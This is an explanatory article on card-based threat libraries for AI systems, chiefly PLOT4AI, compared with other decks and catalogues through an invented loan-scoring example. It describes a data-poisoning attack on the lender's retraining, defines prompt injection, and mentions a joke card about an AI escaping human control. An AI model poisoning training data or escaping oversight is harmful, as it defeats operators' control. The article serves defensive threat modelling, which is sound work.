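# Card-based threat libraries for AI systems, compared with MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

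## What threat modelling is and what a threat library adds

Threat modelling is a structured review of a system's design to identify what can go wrong and decide what to do about it. Security engineers developed it for ordinary software, much of it at Microsoft after 1999, and many people who write about it still assume that anything that goes wrong will be an attack. That assumption is too narrow for an AI system, where a threat is better defined as any way the system could cause damage, with or without an attacker.

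A threat library is a stored collection of threats that reviewers draw on, so that the review does not depend on what they happen to remember. Some libraries are reference lists, or threat catalogues, such as MITRE ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems, and the Top 10 lists from OWASP, a software security foundation. Others are decks of cards, where each card has a question for the design team, an explanation and usually some suggested measures. PLOT4AI, for example, is a deck of 138 cards that cover bias, privacy, safety and accountability as well as security.

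### The four questions

Most current guidance organises a review around four questions that Adam Shostack, then at Microsoft, and others worked out between 2006 and 2014. The first is "What are we working on?" The others are what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the team did a good job. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) defends nearly every word of them. IEEE's *Threat Modeling*, a review of his 2014 book, gives an older version that opens with "What are you building?" Shostack dropped "you" because it made the reviewer sound like an outside consultant, and "building" because it implied that the team had to analyse the whole system, including finished parts, when it is more useful to analyse the part that can still be changed.

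Teams usually answer the first question with a data flow diagram: a drawing of a system's processes, its data stores, the outside parties it deals with and the data that moves between them. Take an invented lender that uses a model to score loan applications. Its diagram, put into words, has five arrows or groups of arrows:

- An applicant sends income, address and loan amount through a web form to the scoring service.
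- A credit bureau, which is a separate company, sends the applicant's credit history to the scoring service.
- The scoring service loads the current model from a model store and sends a score to a loan officer, who decides.
- The decision, and later the repayment record, goes into a store of training data.
- Once a month a retraining process reads the training data and writes a new model to the model store.

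Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* adds trust boundaries, often drawn as dashed red lines, between areas that deserve different levels of trust. Here one line separates the lender from the public internet and another from the bureau. Any data that crosses a line may need checking before the lender relies on it. A reviewer used to ordinary web applications might forget to draw the training data, the model and the retraining loop. *AI Risk Assessment via Threat Modelling* lists all three among the components to map, together with outside dependencies such as open-source libraries.

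Shostack also accepts state machines, message sequences or a whiteboard sketch in place of a data flow diagram. *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018), a survey of twelve methods for the Software Engineering Institute, warns that using a data flow diagram as the only input is limiting, because it cannot represent security-related design decisions. The lender's diagram also shows a store of training data without showing who made the decisions recorded there, or on what grounds.

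Elicitation, in which people name the threats that apply to their system, is part of the second question. Shostack prefers "what can go wrong" to "what are the threats" because the plainer wording lets more people take part and avoids arguments about terminology. For the third question he lists four responses: mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer. The lender could check the origin of every training record (mitigate), stop retraining on new applications (eliminate), make the bureau contractually responsible for its data (transfer), or decide that the problem is not worth fixing (accept). He does not count the repairs as threat modelling. The review may be over once the team is tracking its findings.

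The fourth question began as a mechanical check on whether the team had a diagram and had found some threats, and later also covered whether anyone had filed the tickets and fixed the problems. The version in *What is threat modeling?*, from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, is whether the team did a "good enough" job. Shostack grants that this wording helps beginners but objects that "good enough" is hard to assess. Neither wording gives a measure for judging a finished review, and a team that has a diagram and has closed its tickets can still have missed the most important threat.

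### Threats with and without an attacker

These reviews mix up the terms threat, vulnerability, harm and risk, which the lender example can help distinguish. The threat is that a dishonest broker could file invented applications through the web form and promptly repay the resulting small loans, so that the next retraining shifts the model towards high scores for a certain kind of applicant. The vulnerability is the weakness that makes this possible, which is that the retraining process accepts every record without checking where it came from. The harm is the resulting damage, here the money the lender loses when the broker's accomplices take out large loans and disappear. Risk adds an estimate of how likely all this is and how bad it would be. Tufts University makes the same distinction between threat and risk, describing threats as the things that can go wrong and risk management as dealing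 with their likelihood and impact.

Security specialists call the broker's trick data poisoning. It is an adversarial threat, one that needs somebody acting against the system.

A threat remains even without the broker. The lender's records go back twenty years, and for much of that time its officers turned down people from certain districts whatever their income. A model trained on those decisions reproduces them. Nobody has broken in, every record is genuine, and each component in the diagram works as its designers intended. Retraining may not help, because the lender only observes repayment by people it lent to, so it never gets the records that could correct the model. This is a non-adversarial threat, and it harms the applicants.

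Privacy regulators have long made a similar distinction. The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, writes that risks to people's rights may come from authorised processing of their data as well as from breaches. Security guidance tends to make less allowance for this. According to Tufts University, a well-written threat describes the actor who exploits the vulnerability, any preconditions, what the actor does, and the consequences for assets and users. The poisoning has all four elements. The unfair model has preconditions and consequences but no actor, so a team that follows this template strictly will either drop the finding or invent an actor.

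Poisoning and unfairness also call for different measures. Against poisoning, *AI Risk Assessment via Threat Modelling* recommends policies on the provenance and integrity of data and strict access controls on the training set. These would not fix the unfair model, because its training data is already authentic and properly guarded. The lender would have to compare scores across groups of applicants and reconsider whether the model should predict past decisions at all.

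There is still a case for starting from the attacker. Tufts University calls thinking like an attacker the most important and difficult part of threat modelling. That seems right for security, because attackers look for assumptions that the designers never examined. But the Threat Modeling Manifesto lists exaggerated attention to adversaries among the habits that spoil a review, even though it defines threat modelling only in terms of security and privacy. The list for an AI system needs both attacks and threats that involve no attacker, partly because the two can produce the same symptoms. A run of unjustified refusals in one district could come from poisoned data or from old prejudice, and a team that has thought of only one of these causes won't look for the other.

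### STRIDE and LINDDUN

Two sets of categories appear in nearly every discussion of the second question. The first, STRIDE, covers security. According to Shevchenko and colleagues, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised it in 1999 and Microsoft adopted it in 2002. The name stands for six types of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone or something else), tampering (modifying data without permission), repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (doing something without authorisation). Each type violates a property that a secure system should have. For example, spoofing violates authentication and tampering violates integrity.

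The categories fit AI only loosely, even for attacks. The broker's poisoning counts as spoofing if he uses false identities. It counts as tampering only under a loose definition, because he never alters a stored record and submits everything through a public form. The unfair model fits no category, since all six properties hold while it turns people away.

LINDDUN covers privacy and comes from KU Leuven, a Belgian university. Its seven types, under the current names that Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026), in *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, use, are these:

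- Linking: connecting pieces of data to learn more about a person or group.
- Identifying: working out who someone is.
- Non-repudiation: holding proof that stops a person from plausibly denying something.
- Detecting: inferring a person's involvement from the mere existence of data.
- Data disclosure: collecting, storing or sharing more personal data than necessary.
- Unawareness and unintervenability: leaving people uninformed about the use of their data, or without control over it.
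- Non-compliance: departing from law, standards or good practice in handling data.

Some names are slightly different in older documents, such as linkability for linking. The third type, non-repudiation, shows that privacy and security can have opposite goals. LINDDUN treats it as a possible harm when a user cannot deny an action, whereas STRIDE treats it as a failure when the user can.

Explicit categories are useful because most companies, according to the Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks*, readily think of only data disclosure and non-compliance. LINDDUN also comes closer than STRIDE to covering the lender's second problem. Its unawareness and unintervenability categories cover applicants who do not know that a model scored them or who cannot contest the score, and non-compliance may cover the legal side. But none of its seven threat types is unfairness itself.

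### Taxonomy, library, method

STRIDE's six types are a taxonomy, or set of categories. A library or catalogue holds entries, which are much more specific. For example, an entry under the category "Tampering" in the card game Elevation of Privilege describes an attacker who replays old data undetected because the code attaches no time stamps or sequence numbers. A developer can check whether this is true of a particular arrow in the diagram.

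A method is a series of steps that leads from a design to a list of threats. In *Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation*, Sion, Wuyts and colleagues distinguish between examining a diagram one element at a time and one interaction at a time. *Question 2*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives an example of such a step. The analysts check a single data flow, the sending of a person's sample to a technician, against the LINDDUN threat types. They keep linking as a threat because knowing that the technician works on one disease reveals something about the sample. They dismiss the other types and give a reason for each. For example, the sample has to stay identifiable for the workflow to function, and the person has given informed consent. The record of dismissals is as useful as the one threat they keep, since a later reader can check the reasons.

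One name often covers more than one of these things. LINDDUN is a taxonomy, a library (its categories branch into trees of more specific threats, with examples) and a family of methods. Descriptions of PLOT4AI conflict. The OECD's *PLOT4AI* entry, in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, describes it as offering "a structured methodology" as well as a collection of threats. OWASP's *Threat generation* documents a diagramming tool that lists PLOT4AI with STRIDE and LINDDUN in a menu of "methodologies". The user's choice determines which threat types they can attach to a diagram. Liao and colleagues, however, count PLOT4AI among the resources that provide no methodology for eliciting concrete threats from a system's design.

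This is largely a dispute about a word. PLOT4AI sorts its threats by stages of an AI system's life, which gives a team some idea of when to ask which questions. But it doesn't give a procedure for getting from the lender's five arrows to a list of threats, so Liao and colleagues seem right on the stricter meaning. A reviewer who reads "We used PLOT4AI" can therefore tell that the team had the cards, but not whether anyone checked each part of the design against them.

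OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project* sorts techniques by which of the four questions they answer. By that scheme, a threat library mainly helps with the second question, what can go wrong, and partly with the third, what to do about it, when its entries suggest measures. The team still has to diagram the system and judge whether it did a good job. A library adds knowledge that the team lacks. Tufts University tells readers that many threats are highly technical and that they are unlikely to think of every threat on their own. The obvious weakness is that a library contains only what somebody thought to write down.

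### From Elevation of Privilege to PLOT4AI

The card format started as a way to get developers to take part. According to Shostack + Associates' *Elevation of Privilege Game*, Shostack created Elevation of Privilege after hearing the software engineering researcher Laurie Williams describe a game called Protection Poker. Microsoft's *EoP Cards* has a 2009 copyright line, but the game is usually dated to 2010 because it was first released to the public that March, at the RSA security conference. Pulikkathara (2010), a Microsoft product manager, reports in the post *RSA Conference* that the company had printed 6,000 decks and gave away about 1,000 on the first full day.

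The deck's suits are the six STRIDE threat types. Players score points by linking the threat on a card to a diagram of their own system. The aces are meant to make up for threats missing from the library, and a player uses one by naming an attack that no card clearly covers. In *Elevation of Privilege*, Shostack (2014) prints the text of the cards with comments and explains that there is no two of tampering because the designers could not find another threat common enough to deserve a card. Nearly every card begins with "An attacker". A few, such as the king of repudiation ("The system has no logs"), instead describe weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The deck inspired many others, including OWASP Cornucopia in 2012.

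Denning, Friedman and Kohno (2013) took a looser approach in *The Security Cards*, developed at the University of Washington. Each of the 42 cards has a topic, a photograph, examples and questions to prompt thinking, but none names a technical flaw. The topics fall into four dimensions: human impact, and the adversary's motivations, resources and methods. In the suggested exercise, groups of three to five people rank the cards by relevance to their system and by the risk they present. The human impact cards include relationships, emotional wellbeing and the biosphere, but the harm still comes from an adversary. Shevchenko and colleagues class the deck as a brainstorming technique rather than a formal method.

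Wuyts, Sion and Joosen (2020), in *LINDDUN GO*, presented a lightweight, card-based version of the LINDDUN privacy method. The full method is hard to start using because it requires expertise in both privacy and threat modelling. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LINDDUN GO for Privacy Threat Modeling* identifies this as the problem LINDDUN GO's developers wanted to solve. The cards use LINDDUN's privacy categories, which shift attention to damage that the organisation running the system can cause through its normal business.

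Isabel Barberá created PLOT4AI as a card game modelled on LINDDUN GO, according to the notes of an interview on The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast, and extended LINDDUN's focus on software development to the stages of an AI system's life cycle. The notes expand the name as "Privacy Library Of Threats 4 Artificial Intelligence"; the OECD's entry uses "Practical" instead of "Privacy", which suits the wider scope better. *PLOT4AI 2.0* (Barberá, 2025) dates the first version to 2022, after three years of research and seven months before the launch of ChatGPT. That version had 86 threats. Version 2.0 increased the number to 138, with new entries for generative AI and agents.

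## What the PLOT4AI cards contain

One side of each printed PLOT4AI card from 2022 is devoted to a question for the team. The other side has recommendations for mitigating the threat and links to further reading, according to *PLOT4ai*, Agile Stationery's shop page for the deck. The OECD also lists an explanation of the risk among a card's contents. Each card belongs to one of eight categories, and marks on the right show the development phases in which the threat is most likely to arise.

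### The fields of a card

For the lender with the loan-scoring model, a card about its history of prejudiced decisions might look like this. The wording is made up, but the fields are the ones in the deck.

- Category: Bias, Fairness & Discrimination.
- Question: Could the decisions in our training data have been unfair to some groups of applicants?
- Phases: input and output.
- Explanation: A model that learns from past lending decisions repeats the prejudices behind them, even if every record is accurate.
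- Measures: Compare the scores of applicants with similar incomes across districts. Check how officers justified refusals in earlier decades. Consider training the model to predict something else.
- Sources: Links to research on credit scoring and to guidance on equal treatment.

The explanation helps everyone answer the same question. Without it, a data scientist could take "unfair" to mean that the sample is unbalanced while a lawyer takes it to mean unlawful discrimination, and they might not realize at first that this is why they disagree.

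The measures help teams decide what to do after eliciting threats. They have to be fairly general because they are written without knowledge of the particular system, but some are much more useful than others. In The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast's *Embedding Privacy by Design & Threat Modeling for AI* (2023), Barberá says that everybody talks about bias but teams do not know very well how to test for it. They also need to know which tool suits their case and how to interpret its results. Such a team could act on a measure like comparing scores across districts at similar incomes, but "test for bias" would not help it.

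The links let a reviewer check what a card is based on, such as an experiment, a regulation or somebody's opinion. PLOT4AI's website, *Practical Library Of Threats 4 Artificial Intelligence*, explains that Barberá names her sources on the cards or in a separate reference list, and that some of the content is her own. A card with few links may therefore reflect her professional experience. Such experience is a legitimate basis for a prompt, but a reviewer who has to persuade a sceptical manager would want to know that a card relies on it.

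The 2022 version has four phases: design, input (preparing the data), modelling and output. A card's phases are independent of its category and only suggest when the threat is more probable. Barberá explained this on the podcast after the host read out the categories as if two belonged to each phase. Her example is an accessibility card marked for design and output. A team preparing data can probably set that card aside, but should return to it once the system is in use.

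The lender retrains its model every month, so the phases repeat. A card marked "input" that the team dealt with before launch applies again to each new batch of training data. When the team records that it considered a card, it also needs to record the date and model version so that a later reader can tell whether the answer still holds.

*PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses language models to find privacy threats. It criticises PLOT4AI's way of eliciting threats because it "lacks lifecycle alignment". This seems to conflict with the phase marks on PLOT4AI's cards, which the first version already had, but the paper may mean a stricter kind of alignment. In its tool, each data flow in the diagram has a lifecycle stage, as does each threat the language model reports for that flow. In PLOT4AI only the cards have phases, so the team has to work out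 which parts of its own system they concern.

### Which answer signals a threat

Which answer to a yes-or-no question signals a threat depends on the wording. The worrying answer is yes to "Could the decisions in our training data have been unfair?" but no to "Can we trace every training record to its origin?" People who go quickly through a deck with both kinds of question will sometimes tick the wrong box. Anyone who later finds "yes" beside a card number has to look up the card to know whether it signals a threat.

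It is safer to write each finding as a sentence about the system, such as "We cannot trace training records from before 2015 to the officer who made the decision." The team should also record each "not sure" answer, with the name of a person who will find out. If nobody at the lender knows whether the records are traceable, the team should not assume they are.

### The eight categories

The 2022 deck and version 2.0 both have eight categories, but all the names are different. The table lists the new names, as the OECD gives them, beside the closest old ones. The pairing is based only on the names, so individual cards may have moved to other categories. The last column illustrates the kind of concern in each category with invented questions about the lender.

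| Version 2.0 (2025) | Closest category of 2022 | A question about the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Data & Data Governance | Technique & Processes | Can we trace each training record to its origin? |
| Privacy & Data Protection | Identifiability & Linkability | Does the credit bureau send us more about applicants than the score requires? |
| Bias, Fairness & Discrimination | No direct counterpart; Ethics & Human Rights is closest | Do people in some districts get lower scores at the same income? |
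| Safety & Environmental Impact | Safety | Could a faulty score reach the loan officer without anyone noticing? |
| Cybersecurity | Security | Could someone shift the model by sending in invented applications? |
| Ethics & Fundamental Rights | Ethics & Human Rights | Could a refusal stop someone from finding a home? |
| Transparency & Accessibility | Accessibility; Unawareness | Do applicants know that a model scored them? |
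| Accountability & Oversight | Non-compliance, in part | Does the loan officer have the time and authority to overrule a score? |

The old names show how much the first version owed to LINDDUN GO. Agile Stationery counts four categories from LINDDUN GO and five new ones, but these make eight rather than nine because PLOT4AI merged identifiability and linkability. Unawareness and non-compliance kept their names, and Barberá kept similar colours for the cards. She defines unawareness as a lack of information, meaning that the organisation does not tell people what they ought to know. LINDDUN's other three threat types (non-repudiation, detecting and data disclosure) did not become categories, although some cards may deal with them.

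Version 2.0 no longer uses any of the LINDDUN category names. Bias now has its own category, so a reviewer can more easily see whether a team has considered it. The "Non-compliance" heading is gone, and "Accountability & Oversight" covers somewhat different issues, since an organisation can comply with every rule that applies to it and still have nobody responsible for monitoring the model.

One category name still includes "ethics", although Barberá has doubts about the word. In the podcast she calls ethics too abstract for engineering teams and prefers to translate it into requirements, for instance by starting from fundamental rights or asking who the system will affect. PLOT4AI's website warned users of the first version that ethics cards could take longer than usual to answer and suggested a separate session for them.

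One problem can belong in several categories. If the lender turns down an applicant because of an old prejudice, gives no explanation and offers no way to contest the score, the problem fits at least four. Arguing about which one is right is rarely worthwhile. Categories help people find cards and notice gaps, but the choice of category doesn't change the finding.

Seven of the eight categories have names that do not mention security, which is a large difference from STRIDE or any catalogue of attacks. The names show the range of subjects but do not prove that the deck gives each one equal weight, because neither the OECD's entry nor Barberá's description of version 2.0 breaks down the total number of cards by category. The project publishes all the cards in one JSON file, so a reviewer can count the cards in each category with a short script.

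The cybersecurity category may also cover less than its name suggests. Barberá explained in 2023 that the deck did not include all of security because most security threats are the same for AI as for any other technology, so she looked for those specific to AI. She was talking about the first version, and the second may cover more. Still, the lender should rely on an ordinary security review, not PLOT4AI, to find problems such as a stolen administrator password or an unpatched web server.

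### How Barberá compiled the deck

Barberá studied computational linguistics and worked for IBM for more than ten years before specialising in privacy and security on her own. She also contributes to European standards on AI risk management and AI cybersecurity, according to WHY2025's *Isabel Barberá*, her speaker profile for a Dutch hacker camp. PLOT4AI started in 2019, when she realised during a client visit that LINDDUN left out too much of what could go wrong with AI. She says the research took her out of her comfort zone, from privacy into human rights, physical and other harm, and security problems specific to AI.

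She says the library draws on more than 200 sources. The project's website lists them as white papers, guidelines, best practices, articles, blogs and regulations, including the EU's AI Act when it was still a proposal. Using such a wide range was sensible because much of the practical knowledge on the subject had not reached the journals, but it also means that the sources differ greatly in quality.

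Savaliya and colleagues built the list of attacks for their tool more formally. They searched publications from 2016 to 2025 with set keywords and kept only sources that described privacy risks specific to the AI lifecycle, discussed mitigation or regulation, and gave enough technical detail. About 30 sources remained. Another researcher could repeat that search and dispute the criteria. Barberá's selection depends far more on her own judgement. She admits that she does not know everything and invites people to send corrections and new threats through GitHub.

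A list built from a narrow, repeatable search is better for supporting a claim about which privacy attacks the literature describes. For prompting a team that has never thought about these problems, it probably matters more that somebody with long experience of such teams wrote the questions. However, if PLOT4AI has no card for a threat, Barberá may simply not have come across it or not have thought it deserved one.

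Version 2.0, which appeared in May 2025, adds threats for generative AI, for agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks on their own), and for what Barberá calls complex deployment environments. If the lender let a language model write its refusal letters, or let an agent ask applicants for missing documents, the 2022 deck would be a poor guide to what could go wrong. The total rose by 52 cards, or 60 percent, but this net figure does not show how many of the old cards she rewrote, merged or dropped.

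Sources give several different totals, mainly because they describe different versions or round the number:

- The figure of 86 belongs to the first version. Barberá confirmed it in the 2023 interview, and the PLOT4ai package on npm, a registry for JavaScript software, still gave it in May 2024.
- The OECD has "100+", which is correct for version 2.0 but very rounded.
- Wikipedia's *Draft:PLOT4AI*, an article that had not passed review in early 2026, has "more than 130".
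- A post of June 2025 on the blog AppSec Adventures has 138. Barberá's talk description has "over 138", which is probably just loose wording, as no source gives a higher number.

The correct total for version 2.0 is therefore 138. Savaliya and colleagues still describe PLOT4AI as a catalogue of 86 threats, nine months after the new version came out, so their criticism may apply only to the old deck. The same could be true of other studies and of a company's own review, so any report of a PLOT4AI review should always give the version number.

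### Mechanisms, missing processes and legal duties

PLOT4AI mixes different kinds of threats. Some of the questions in the table above are about a sequence of events that leads to damage, such as the broker's invented applications. Others are about a process that ought to exist, such as checking where training data comes from. Still others are about duties the law may impose, such as telling applicants that a model scored them.

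Strictly speaking, only the mechanism is a threat. A missing process is closer to a vulnerability, because it lets damage happen or go unnoticed. Breaking the law differs from both. It may harm people directly, as when they never learn that they could contest a score, or it may mainly lead to a fine for the lender.

There is a good case for having all of these in one deck. Barberá says that many of the problems she sees in start-ups come from a lack of ordinary control. Nobody has settled who may use which data sets or who can change a model's parameters, and nobody monitors the running system. A list of attacks would cover poisoning, but not the fact that no one on such a team is in charge of the training data. The team might then block the broker's trick but remain vulnerable to the next one. Barberá uses the cards when she mentors start-ups, and she describes the session as an eye-opener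 after which they see what to correct. This is her impression of her own tool, but it is plausible because these companies have no compliance department to ask such questions.

Asking legal questions early can also save work. If the lender has to give applicants a reason for a refusal, that limits which models it can use, and the engineers may have to start again if they learn this after building one.

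This makes the cards less precise, which becomes obvious when a team tries to attach its findings to a diagram. The team can trace a poisoning attack through the lender's data flow diagram, from the web form to the training data to the model, but the diagram has no arrow for a problem such as nobody being responsible for the training data. Savaliya and colleagues also criticize PLOT4AI for lacking a systematic mapping to system architecture, and this criticism is stronger than the one they make about the lifecycle.

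Threat Dragon, OWASP's diagramming tool, has a partial mapping of PLOT4AI, with a table in its documentation showing which categories users can attach to each part of a diagram. The table gives only initials (T, A, I, S, S, U, E, N), but these match the 2022 categories in order, from Technique & Processes to Non-compliance. If that reading is right, users can attach safety, unawareness and ethics threats only to actors, the people or outside systems that exchange data with the system. If the lender's team filed its prejudiced model under ethics, it would have to attach the finding to the applicant instead of the scoring service, which is what needs fixing. Users can avoid this by switching the diagram to a "Generic" type that allows any threat on any element. The restriction comes from OWASP, not the cards, but it shows that broad categories are an awkward fit for data-flow diagrams.

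Counting findings also becomes less meaningful. Suppose the lender's team writes down that invented applications could shift the model, that nobody checks the origin of training data, and that the lender could not show a regulator where its data came from. All three findings share one underlying weakness, and one good control might deal with them all. A review that lists forty such items is not necessarily more thorough than one that lists fifteen.

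Teams also need different evidence to close different kinds of finding. An engineer can test a mechanism by sending invented applications to a copy of the system and checking whether the model shifts. For a missing process, someone has to show that a named person now does the checks and records them. A legal finding needs a lawyer's judgement, which applies to one jurisdiction and may go out of date. Barberá seems to have recognised that the cards leave much of this open. In the 2023 interview she described a companion framework, SARAI, with more than 100 controls that build on PLOT4AI's risks, each with recommendations on what evidence to collect. She planned to publish it at the beginning of 2024.

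A team also shouldn't treat a question about harm as settled just because the system complies with the law. Barberá herself says that something can be lawful without being responsible. The lender might satisfy every rule on informing applicants and still turn down people from the same districts as before.

A team can recover some precision by adding a consequence to every finding about a process. "Nobody checks the origin of training data" then becomes "Nobody checks the origin of training data, so invented applications can reach the monthly retraining." The team can place the second version in the diagram and test it. If the team cannot think of a consequence, the gap may still be worth closing, but it probably belongs on a list of governance tasks.

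### Licence, upkeep and use

PLOT4AI is free to use under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA 4.0. Anyone can copy and adapt the cards, including commercially, as long as they credit the source and release any adapted version they share under the same terms. For example, a bank could add its own cards about lending and use them internally, but if it published the adapted deck, it would have to let others reuse it.

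The OECD lists PLOT4AI as an online deck, an assessment tool, downloads in PDF and other formats, and printed cards. The JSON file is the best reference for exact wording because the online deck takes its text from it. The printed deck that Agile Stationery sold for £47, which was out of stock by October 2025, was the 2022 version, so a team that borrows a printed deck may well have 86 cards and nothing on agents.

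Ecosyste.ms' *Practical Library Of Threats 4 Artificial Intelligence*, an index page for the project's GitHub files, dates the last change to 19 June 2025, about a month after the release of version 2.0. As of the index's last check in January 2026, the library had gone nearly seven months without an update. Barberá said in 2023 that she kept updating it as new guidance and standards came out. She may well have revised individual cards, but the total apparently stayed at 86 until the large 2025 release. A team reviewing an agent or another fast-changing kind of system should check the file's date and search for newer threats itself.

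There is little public evidence of how many people use the deck. In January 2026, the GitHub project had 33 stars (which users give to bookmark or approve of a project) and seven copies made by other users. Those numbers are small, but they exclude people who only download a PDF or buy the cards. The OECD includes PLOT4AI in its catalogue of tools, but this is little evidence of its quality because the OECD states that it does not vet or endorse the tools it lists. The entry's section for users to describe their experience was still empty in January 2026.

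The support in Threat Dragon is better established. According to OWASP's release table, version 2.1.2 added PLOT4AI threats in November 2023, and OWASP's *Threat Dragon version 2.0* lists PLOT4AI among five supported sets of threats. As recently as September 2026, SecOpsTM, another OWASP project, still included PLOT4AI in a comparison of what such tools offer. But the documentation uses the initials of the 2022 categories, and the page for version 2.0 still uses the older form of PLOT4AI's name, with "Privacy". A team using the 2025 cards in Threat Dragon should expect to translate between the two sets of categories, and should note each card's number in the text of the finding.

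## Other card decks for AI systems and how to choose among them

Several other decks are shorter than PLOT4AI, or more technical, or cover only one of its subjects. They also differ in how much of a threat the card spells out and how much the team has to work out for itself. The broker who files invented loan applications could turn up in three forms:

- A closed question about a specific weakness, such as "Can we trace every training record to its origin?"
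- A playing card that states an attack, such as "An attacker submits false records that your model later learns from."
- An open prompt that names one aspect of an attack, such as money as a motive.

To answer the question, people mainly need to know their own system. To use the playing card, they need someone who can tell whether the attack would work on their design. With the prompt, the team has to think of the attack, so it helps most when someone present already knows how such attacks work.

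### Playing cards that state an attack

Elevation of MLsec adapts Shostack's Elevation of Privilege to machine learning. Sørensen (2024), in *Elevation of MLsec*, describes 52 cards, of which 48 each state a risk and four are wildcards for which players think of a risk themselves. The shop page for the printed deck, Agile Stationery's *Elevation of Machine Learning (ML) Security Card Game*, lists 68 cards. The other 16 are probably instructions and reference cards.

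Most of the content comes from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a US research group that published a risk analysis of a generic machine learning system in 2020 and one of large language models in 2024. The 2020 analysis divides the system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, with a tenth category for the system as a whole. Sørensen reduced these to four suits: dataset, input, model and output. Sørensen put risks from a process into a neighbouring suit, so those from assembling the data are under "dataset" and those from the learning algorithm are under "model". Retraining has no suit of its own, so the lender's reviewers would have to look in both "dataset" and "model" for the risks of its monthly retraining.

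A few cards come from OWASP's Top 10 for large language model applications. The 2020 analysis lists 78 risks, so at least 30 of them have no card of their own. The game's makers at Kantega, a Norwegian IT company, acknowledge in *How can we secure AI systems with gamification?* that they picked the risks by hand and that the deck is not comprehensive.

The game works like Spades, in which players follow the suit led if they can and the highest card wins unless somebody plays a trump. Dataset cards are always trumps. As in Elevation of Privilege, players have to link each card to a diagram of their own system. The team adds any risk that needs work to its issue tracker. The cards don't include countermeasures, so the team has to find those elsewhere.

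At least one player has to understand how the system learns. Someone at the lender who reads that an attacker can corrupt a dataset still has to recognize that submissions to the public web form end up in the training data within a month.

Sørensen tried the deck on 39 IT students, who played for an hour in five groups. Of the 26 who gave feedback, six called the game instructive and six complained about poor explanations of the rules. The groups had seven or eight members, although the game is for three to six players, and this probably made the sessions work less well. He does not report how many threats the students found, and he warns that the results may not apply to professionals.

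Teams have been able to play online since June 2025 at Copi, OWASP's site for such games, according to *OWASP Cornucopia version 2.3 release* (2025) by Johan Sydseter, who works on OWASP's Cornucopia card game. In *Does the AI do the threat modeling of your software?*, Sydseter writes that he has used the deck on new AI features at his employer, the software company Admincontrol.

OWASP now has AI cards too. *The 25th Anniversary Edition of OWASP Cornucopia* (Sydseter, 2026) announced a set of 158 playing cards that combines the existing deck for web applications with a new Companion Edition. Two of the six suits in the Companion Edition are about AI: one on large language models, by Moritz Krause and Torben Neumann, and one on agents, by Adrian Sroka. The other four cover cloud services, web front ends, attacks by bots, and DevOps (the practices and tools teams use to build and release software).

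Sydseter's *Introducing a OWASP Game for threat modeling Agentic AI, Cloud, Devops, Frontend* advises teams building on a language model to play the web deck together with the language model suit, which can replace one of the web suits or be added to them. This makes sense because most of such an application is ordinary software. The threats in both AI suits are also matched to ATLAS and to OWASP's AI lists, which saves work for a team that has to report its findings in those terms.

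There is no good evidence yet on how well the new suits work. Sydseter cites anonymous surveys at Admincontrol in which participants rated their Cornucopia sessions 4.5 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4.7 for relevance to their jobs. But these ratings cover sessions since 2023, before the AI suits existed, and people can enjoy a session that misses important threats.

These decks are a poor fit for the lender's other problem, past prejudice in its records. Kantega mentions biased data alongside poisoned data, so Elevation of MLsec may touch on it. But a security deck is likely to present bias as a fault in the model, and the team would still have to ask how the refusals affect applicants.

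### Scenarios and closed questions

*Let's play Singularity!*, a digital deck from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, requires much less technical knowledge. It has 35 cards, one of which is a joke about an AI that escapes human control. Each card opens with a scenario, such as a product that uses historical data to make predictions or decisions. It then gives a short answer to the question "Is there a risk?", four to six possible next steps, and the people who could be involved. On the card about bias, those people include data scientists, data protection staff and lawyers.

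The scenario lets a team sort the cards quickly. Anyone at the lender can tell that the card on historical data and the "Life chances" card, which mentions finance, apply to them, and that the card on deepfakes does not. A product manager or lawyer can participate fully. The deck covers a wide range of topics for its size, with cards on energy use, copyright, overreliance and vulnerable users as well as data poisoning.

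The cards are brief, though, and Thoughtworks cites no sources for them. None is specifically about agents. Three cards list threat modelling among the next steps: those on confidentiality, cybersecurity and prompt injection (wording an input so that a model does something its operator did not intend). The deck is therefore better for deciding which subjects need a technical review than for doing one.

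Four to eight people play on a video call and sort each card into "Acceptable Risk", "Future Puzzle" or "Action Plan". Under the rules, a scribe writes down only the puzzles and plans, and the group discards the acceptable risks. This is a mistake if anyone has to judge the review later, because they could not tell whether the team accepted the risk of data poisoning, for example, or never reached that card. Adding a line to the notes for each discarded card, saying why the team accepted the risk, would fix this.

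LINDDUN GO covers only privacy, but in more depth. The 2024 edition has 33 threat cards, according to Agile Stationery's *LINDDUN GO Privacy Threat Modeling Cards*, compared with 35 in the original. Each card describes a threat, with examples and consequences. It also names one or more hotspots, the places in a system where the threat can arise, and has questions for deciding whether it does. The hotspots link the card to the diagram, which PLOT4AI doesn't do. Players draw cards at random and check every hotspot on each one, which typically takes several hours.

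Even with the questions, users need expertise. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of LINDDUN GO for Privacy Threat Modeling*, three people who had never used LINDDUN applied the cards to a planned electric-car charging point that relies on household electricity data. The examples on one card kept them from recording a threat that did not apply. But they could not assess the "detecting" cards because their diagram did not show the details these cards depend on, such as error messages and traces of deleted applications. They also found that choosing countermeasures required knowledge of privacy technology that the cards do not supply.

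Answering closed questions takes less knowledge of threats but quite a lot of knowledge about the system, and some of that knowledge may not exist yet at the design stage. In return, the questions can raise subjects that nobody on the team would have thought of. The Open University gives the example of a team that routinely assumes its users are adults until it reaches PLOT4AI's question about children.

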